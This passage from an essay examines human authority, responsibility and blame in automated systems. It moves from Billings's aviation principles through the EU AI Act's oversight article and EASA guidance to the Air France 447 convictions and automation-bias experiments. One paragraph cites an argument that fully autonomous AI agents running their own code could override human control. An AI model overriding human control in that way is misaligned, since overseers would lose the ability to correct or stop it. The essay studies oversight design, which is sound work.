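The closest match to Billings's "command" in Friedman's work is autonomy. In *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) define it as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. They announced a workshop on how designers could protect it.

Their example was a colleague they called Jim, who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office. After his first session, he found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell whether anybody was watching or listening. He attached an index card that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

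Jim had the authority to decide who could see into his office, but the equipment gave him no control over it. The engine controller that Billings called potentially insubordinate left pilots in the same position.

The workshop considered four ways in which a system can undermine a user's autonomy. The system may lack a function the user needs, as Jim's camera did, make the function too complicated to use, or hide how it works. Its makers may also give false information about what it can do. Designers who avoided all four would satisfy much of what Billings meant by subordinate, comprehensible and informative automation. Mail filters were one of the workshop's examples. A filter may usually delete the right messages, but a user who cannot see its rules cannot tell whether it follows her priorities. Her position is much like that of the AERA 2 controller who could not judge the computer's proposals.

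User autonomy serves the user's own goals, whereas a captain has command in order to carry out a duty to other people. The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 acted on his own decisions and goals, and the autopilot followed his instructions. He had a great deal of user autonomy but no right to use it as he did. A designer who wanted only to increase autonomy would have had no reason to stop him.

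In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed adding user autonomy to the usual standards for judging software agents, such as competence, reliability and trust, and discussed when designers can justifiably restrict it. The workshop accepted that safety might require restricting users who were malicious or who meant well but had poor judgment. A designer could use that reasoning to defend both a secure cockpit door and Airbus's hard limits.

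Billings argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible. Friedman and Nissenbaum did not argue that users must have control for that reason, although they said that their work on autonomy built on their earlier work on responsible computer use, and cited Friedman and Millett's interviews and Nissenbaum's paper on accountability. In Friedman and colleagues' list of twelve values, autonomy and accountability are separate entries with separate sources, so a designer could provide one and neglect the other.

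### The nuclear proposal

Engineers outside aviation took up Billings's argument directly. In *Development of a Framework of Human-Centered Automation for the Nuclear Industry*, Nelson and Haney of the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory urged reactor designers to adopt a framework like his. They had studied pilots' errors with automation for NASA, and they thought Billings's memorandum should be "required reading" for anyone bringing advanced technology into control rooms.

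At the time, most digital equipment in nuclear control rooms had replaced analog equipment without changing what the operators did. Nelson and Haney expected this to change, and wanted the industry to find the new kinds of human error before the new plants were running. They proposed reviewing experience in aviation, petrochemical plants and foreign reactors, followed by a framework that regulators and industry would ideally write together.

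They reproduced all of Billings's conditions, from command to the knowledge of others' intent. But they also copied, unchanged, the premise that "the pilot" bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and did not argue that a reactor operator has the same responsibility.

A senior operator at a nuclear plant probably doesn't have the same responsibility for safety as an aircraft captain. Under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, prime responsibility for a plant's safety rests with the license holder, which is normally a company. US rules do give the senior operator something like a captain's emergency authority, since a plant may depart from its license conditions to protect the public in an emergency, but only if a licensed senior operator approves. A nuclear framework could therefore keep Billings's requirements about information and predictability, which depend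 on the danger of mistakes, but would need a different argument about who is responsible.

Nelson and Haney's paper is evidence that Billings influenced two researchers in another industry. It doesn't show that the industry adopted his framework.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they called meaningful human control over autonomous systems, such as weapons and self-driving cars:

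- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and recognizes her own moral responsibility for it.

The A320's stall protection can satisfy the tracking condition without any action by the pilot, because it responds to the reasons people have for not stalling an aircraft. The Qantas A330 failed the condition in 2008, when its computers acted on false data. A company that deployed a system nobody there understood would fail the tracing condition.

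Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's proposal includes Billings's premise that a person is responsible and part of his requirement that people be informed. Its tracking condition also requires some predictability, at least in that the system must keep responding to the right reasons. But the proposal does not require the operator to be involved or able to intervene, or the machine to monitor the operator. A designer could satisfy the tracing condition while the person in the cockpit knew very little. Billings would have objected, because the designer isn't there to recover the aircraft.

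The proposal is more clearly connected to Friedman's work than to Billings's. Friedman and colleagues credit van den Hoven with leading the introduction of value-sensitive design in Europe. Tracing also resembles their definition of accountability, but it also requires understanding.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes a different case for human control. It argues that agents able to write and run their own code without constraints could override human control, and that systems under some human control offer a better balance of expected benefits and risks. This is close to Billings's recovery argument, and both would weaken as the systems improved.

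### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, decide not to follow it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

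The rules in Article 14 include Billings's requirements that people be informed and able to monitor the machine, and much of what he meant by command. They do less to keep people involved. An overseer could meet the legal description while watching a screen for eight hours with nothing to do, and Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people do this badly. Article 14 also doesn't require the machine to monitor the overseer or show her what it is set to do. A separate article on accuracy and robustness covers predictability, but only indirectly.

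Article 14 also differs from Billings's fairness argument in its purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not give the overseer final responsibility for the result, as US regulations do for a pilot in command, so her powers under the article depend on the risk and not on what she must answer for.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to airliners. The Act leaves civil aviation to aviation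 regulators, who must take these requirements into account when they write rules for AI in safety equipment.

### AI guidance from aviation regulators

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists avoiding personification as one of its guiding principles, which means treating AI as a tool and leaving responsibility with people. This is very close to Friedman and Kahn's advice, although the FAA reached it as a regulator that writes rules for people and technical requirements for machines.

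Another principle separates AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use. This distinction is relevant to Billings's requirement of predictability because pilots can become familiar with a system that stays the same, but one that keeps learning might respond differently next month. The roadmap therefore contains his premise of human responsibility and part of his case for predictability. It is a plan for developing safety methods, so it sets no detailed requirements for keeping pilots involved and informed, or for having people and machines monitor each other. The FAA's 2003 design standard already included a rule about keeping the user in command.

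European regulators have gone into more detail. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA left systems with more autonomy for later. It planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

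EASA wants such systems to explain themselves in a form users can understand and at a time when the explanation is useful. Billings asked for the same thing, which he called accountable automation. EASA's guidance on teams of people and AI also comes closer than Article 14 to his last condition, that people and machines know each other's intent, because EASA expects both to work from a shared understanding of the situation.

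But EASA does not require full command at every level of automation. Its 2024 guidance classifies AI systems partly by how much authority the user keeps. The user has full authority over a system that only advises her, and over one that carries out decisions under her direction. She has partial authority when a system makes decisions and acts on them under her supervision. Her authority is limited or absent in the more autonomous systems, which the 2025 proposal does not cover.

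EASA's scale describes how authority can pass from a person to a machine, but it does not by itself transfer any of the pilot's legal responsibility to anyone else. Billings treated command as a consequence of the pilot's responsibility, so he would have asked whether her responsibility decreases at the same rate as her authority.

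## Responsibility without control

If a pilot's authority shrinks while her legal responsibility stays the same, she may have to answer for an accident she could not have prevented. This is the main objection to Billings's argument and to the one from computer ethics. Under both, a person must be responsible, so a company can appear to comply by calling someone the commander, giving her little control, and letting her take the blame when the system fails.

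### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thought this could happen without anyone intending it.

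One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures."

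Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, had already found a similar pattern in the legal history of autopilots. Lawyers and courts kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the flying.

Elish also thought that certification encourages people to blame the pilot. Under the FAA guidance she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, no certified part has malfunctioned, and only the pilot is left to blame. That guidance is for small aircraft, so it is weaker evidence about airliners. But operators could be blamed in the same way wherever regulators test a machine separately from the person who has to take over from it.

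In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down and may have been watching a video. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was at fault if she was watching a video, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people do badly.

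Elish did not claim that operators always take the blame. Newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses, and she suggested this was partly because the public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiry. Her cases show that moral crumple zones exist, but a handful of famous accidents cannot show how common they are. She was also writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not about how courts divide liability.

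### Unfair, concealing or harmful

Critics can make three claims about this kind of blame, each of which needs different evidence: that it is unfair to the operator, that it hides design faults, and that it discourages companies from correcting them.

Whether blame is unfair depends on what the operator could have known and done. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading instruments, which is a strong excuse. A captain who ignores a clear warning has a weaker excuse, even if the aircraft is badly designed. As Nissenbaum pointed out, one person's fault does not reduce another's. Blaming the captain is therefore unfair only if the blame exceeds her own fault, or if people stop looking for others at fault once they have blamed her.

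The claim about hidden faults is more doubtful for Three Mile Island. An Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end, so many readers probably missed it. But one of the presidential commission's central recommendations concerned the design of controls and displays, so engineers who read its report could hardly have missed the problem.

The claim that blame discourages correction is the hardest to show, because nobody knows what a company would have done if the public had blamed someone else. The nuclear industry changed its training and control rooms after Three Mile Island despite the headlines about human error. A famous accident can force changes no matter who is blamed. Blame is probably more likely to prevent correction after small incidents, when a company can attribute a near miss to the crew and nobody outside hears about it.

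### Whether the doctrine invites misuse

Billings's supporters can point to Dekker's recollection that Billings objected to these arrangements as unfair. Friedman and Kahn could reply that they wanted designers to recognize their own responsibility too.

These replies are correct, but they do not settle whether the wording is safe. Nothing in Billings's argument releases the pilot from responsibility if designers fail to give her command. A manufacturer can quote the statements that the pilot is in command and that only people are responsible, while leaving out the requirements that follow.

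Elish gives the example of Tesla's Autosteer software. When Tesla released it in 2015, Elon Musk said that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility" and had to keep their hands on the wheel. The warning was sensible, and drivers could take over at any moment, but a company could issue such a warning without checking whether ordinary drivers can stay attentive in a car that steers itself.

Under a safer version of the principle, a person would answer for an outcome only to the extent that she had the information, time and means to change it. Anyone blaming the captain would then have to show that she had all three. The drawback is that in some accidents nobody in the cockpit would be to blame, and someone else might have to answer.

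### Habsheim, Strasbourg and Nagoya

Courts have to decide who answers, and accident investigators do not. The commission that investigated the crash near Strasbourg stated in BEA's *Accident survenu le 20 janvier 1992 près du Mont Sainte-Odile* that its analysis was not meant to establish fault or assess responsibility. (The BEA is France's accident investigation bureau.)

The A320's first fatal crash led to a prison sentence for its captain. On June 26, 1988, Michel Asseline flew a new Air France A320 carrying passengers low and slow past an air show at Habsheim. The plane hit trees beyond the runway, and three of the 136 people aboard died. Asseline blamed the aircraft, but a French court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to six months in jail. Aviation Week's *Air France A320 Pilot Convicted Of Manslaughter In 1988 Crash* described the verdict as vindicating Airbus, which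 had denied that the fly-by-wire controls caused the crash. The court also convicted the co-pilot, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club behind the show, but only Asseline was sentenced to time in prison, and a higher court lengthened his sentence after he appealed.

Asseline is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. He deliberately flew the aircraft at about 30 feet, so he had much more control over the danger than the operators at Three Mile Island did.

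Both pilots died at Strasbourg, and prosecutors charged six other people with involuntary manslaughter: Airbus's former technical director, two former civil aviation officials, two Air Inter officials and an air traffic controller. In November 2006 a court in Colmar acquitted all six but held Airbus and Air France, Air Inter's former parent company, civilly liable, according to Business Insurance's *Court finds Airbus, Air France liable for 1992 crash* (2006). The companies had to pay the families a total of about €500,000. The court did not immediately explain why they were liable, according to AviationPros' *French Court Says Airbus, Air France Liable for Damages in 1992 Crash*, so the award is poor evidence about the disputed button on the control panel. Business Insurance's *French prosecutors launch air crash appeal* (2006) reported that prosecutors appealed against the acquittals.

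China Airlines at first called reports of human error in the 1994 Nagoya crash unacceptable. By July 1996 it admitted that its pilots' errors had contributed, but pointed out that the Japanese investigators also blamed the aircraft's design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TAIWAN : Airline Admits Error in Deadly 1994 Crash* (1996). It also sued Airbus in France to recover what it might owe the families, FlightGlobal reported. In December 2003 the Nagoya District Court ordered China Airlines to pay 5.026 billion yen and cleared Airbus of liability. The Japan Times' *CAL will not appeal ruling on '94 crash* (2004) reported that the airline accepted the ruling. Japanese prosecutors had dropped their efforts to indict either company, according to FlightGlobal's *Prosecutors drop Nagoya criminal proceedings*.

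The investigators had publicly reported the design fault before the ruling. Under the ruling, Airbus paid none of that compensation. Such rulings could weaken a manufacturer's financial motive to correct a design, though Airbus had offered its modification before the crash.

These cases cannot show whether courts generally prefer to blame pilots. Asseline survived and could stand trial, while the pilots at Strasbourg and Nagoya had died. French law also changed before the trial over Air France 447. Companies became criminally liable only in March 1994, so prosecutors could not have charged Airbus with manslaughter over Habsheim or Strasbourg.

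### Air France 447

On the night of June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so they disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and turned off the stall protection.

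The pilot flying pulled back on his sidestick, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He could have kept it roughly level and waited, because the airspeed readings returned within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but neither pilot acknowledged it. The sidesticks on an Airbus are not linked, so the other pilot could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back.

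The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling with its nose up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning had become misleading because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning stopped during the deepest part of the stall, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid. The aircraft hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

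Search teams took two years to find the flight recorders. In its final report in 2012, the BEA found that the crew had made inappropriate control inputs and had never recognized the stall. It said they might have failed because they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and no display that clearly showed the readings disagreed. Elish points out that American headlines were mostly about the pilots.

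Elish's account of the crash is more qualified than her metaphor. She says the pilots had enough information to react, but that the system had left them badly prepared to act on it. She also cites the suggestion that the two younger pilots had lost, or never developed, the manual skills they needed.

Airbus and Air France also disagreed about the cause. In 2014, a second group of experts, whose report Airbus had requested, blamed the crew's "inappropriate reaction". Trevidic (2015) reported in *Crash du Rio-Paris : la justice annule un rapport d'experts défavorable aux pilotes* that a Paris court annulled the report on procedural grounds after Air France and the victims' families challenged it.

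The crash is mixed evidence for the claim that blaming operators discourages correction. Regulators changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training afterwards, despite the headlines. But an Associated Press investigation, which WTOP summarized in 2026, found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002 and did not replace the tubes until after the crash. The harmful delay came before the accident, while other crews were recovering from the same failure.

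### From acquittal to conviction

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but in 2021 an appeal court sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted both on April 17, 2023. It found that the companies had made some errors of imprudence but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between these and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). It still found them civilly liable (Bir, 2026).

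A court can reasonably reach different answers on these two questions. Suppose, for illustration, that this failure kills five in every 1,000 crews without special training and one in every 1,000 with it. Training would then have prevented

(5 − 1) / 5 = 80 percent

of the crashes among untrained crews. After any one crash, a court could say that training would probably have prevented it, but not that it certainly would have. Families can claim compensation for a lost chance of survival, but a criminal conviction requires a certain causal link.

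Prosecutors appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal heard the case over eight weeks in late 2025. On May 21, 2026, it convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum, as Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) records. In the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed four faults by Airbus:

- It did not add a message that would have told pilots within seconds why the systems had failed.
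- It did not introduce a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident.
- It classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major" when it should have been "hazardous," which kept regulators from ordering corrections or grounding the aircraft.
- It was slow to inform airlines about the danger from ice crystals.

Air France had not trained its crews well enough for this failure. It had also made too little use of their reports of the same icing, which they had encountered repeatedly in 2008 and 2009.

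Nearly all of these faults concern what Billings meant by keeping pilots informed. The captain and his co-pilots had legal authority over the flight, but the companies had not given them the knowledge they needed to use it.

The court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly "but certainly." It rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), an AFP report. On this view, a pilot's mistake does not break the causal chain if someone else's negligence left him unprepared for the situation.

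The court found it certain that the faults had helped to create the situation that made the deaths possible. That is easier to establish than the claim that this crew would certainly have survived with better training. The court did say that a stall procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly, and experts had told it that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. But this shows only that a pilot could have recovered the aircraft. The companies can reasonably argue that some doubt remained about whether these three pilots would have done so.

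AFP also reported that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The phrase makes more sense as a judgment about who deserves punishment than as a statement about causes, which would be false because the aircraft would not have stalled if the pilot had not pulled back. The court itself did not rule out pilot errors. Madec said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them," but they were not on trial, and the court did not need to clear them completely to convict the companies.

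In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and earlier submissions by prosecutors. This is true, although prosecutors had changed their position and asked for convictions in November 2025. Air France noted that courts had previously dismissed its criminal liability. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. It reviews questions of law, so the appeal would be more about the legal test for causation than about what happened in the cockpit. The convictions are not yet final, and the appeal could take years.

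### What a corporate conviction leaves open

A conviction for corporate manslaughter establishes legal responsibility, which differs from moral responsibility in several ways. French law holds a company responsible for offenses that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. A court can convict a company of ordinary negligence that contributed indirectly to a death, but it can convict an individual who contributed indirectly only if the fault was more serious. A court can therefore convict Airbus without convicting anyone who worked there.

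This solves part of the problem of many hands, because families no longer have to find one guilty engineer. Friedman and Kahn would still want an answer to the moral question of who at Airbus kept the failure in the lower category and what they understood at the time. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash, told the Associated Press that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time.

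Moral responsibility can also remain after an acquittal. If the Court of Cassation overturned the convictions because the causal link was too uncertain, the companies would still have been careless. A manager who ignores warnings has done wrong even if nobody can prove that his choice caused a particular death.

The fines are unlikely to change the companies' behavior by themselves. According to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026), the fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Damage to the companies' reputations may matter more.

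Four months later, on September 28, 2026, a Paris court convicted another airline, Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed all 116 people on board, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). Investigators had concluded that iced-up engine sensors led the autothrottle to set too little power, and that the crew did not notice the falling speed in time.

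### Whether answerable people check the machine

One defense of holding operators responsible is that it makes them careful. If so, safety might be a reason to hold a captain responsible even when it is somewhat unfair to her. Psychologists have tested whether people who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to automation bias.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator modeled on a glass cockpit. The automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction correctly, and the pilots could discover this only by checking their instruments. They missed about 55 percent of these failures. The automation also falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments were normal. Every pilot who received the false report shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not occurred.

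The researchers had told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

This second result is a correlation, and the researchers looked for it only after the main comparison had failed. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The study was also small enough to miss a moderate effect. All airline pilots already answer to the law and their employers, and they usually die if they make a catastrophic mistake, so an interview after a simulator flight may not add much to their sense of accountability.

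Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found a clearer effect in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). About 180 students did a simplified flying task on a computer, with an automated aid that was usually right and gauges they could use to check it. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who did not. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit.

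Accountability can make people check machines, at least in a laboratory, but the effect depends on what they have to account for. An airline that tells its pilots to monitor the automation but questions them only about delays may get punctual flights and poor monitoring. Timing may matter too. The students in the laboratory expected to explain themselves within the hour, while the verdict on Air France 447 came almost 17 years after the crash. A remote chance of a trial may do little to keep a pilot attentive on a routine flight.

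More recent experiments give little reason to assume that a responsible professional will catch a machine's errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, diagnostic advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received sound advice. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

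Neither experiment compared people who had to answer for their decisions with people who did not, so neither contradicts the students' results. But the lending and hiring study does point to a limit of accountability, because someone who sees only one application at a time may be unable to notice that a system treats groups differently, however careful she is. Accountability could make her examine each recommendation more closely, but her employer would have to show her the pattern across applications.
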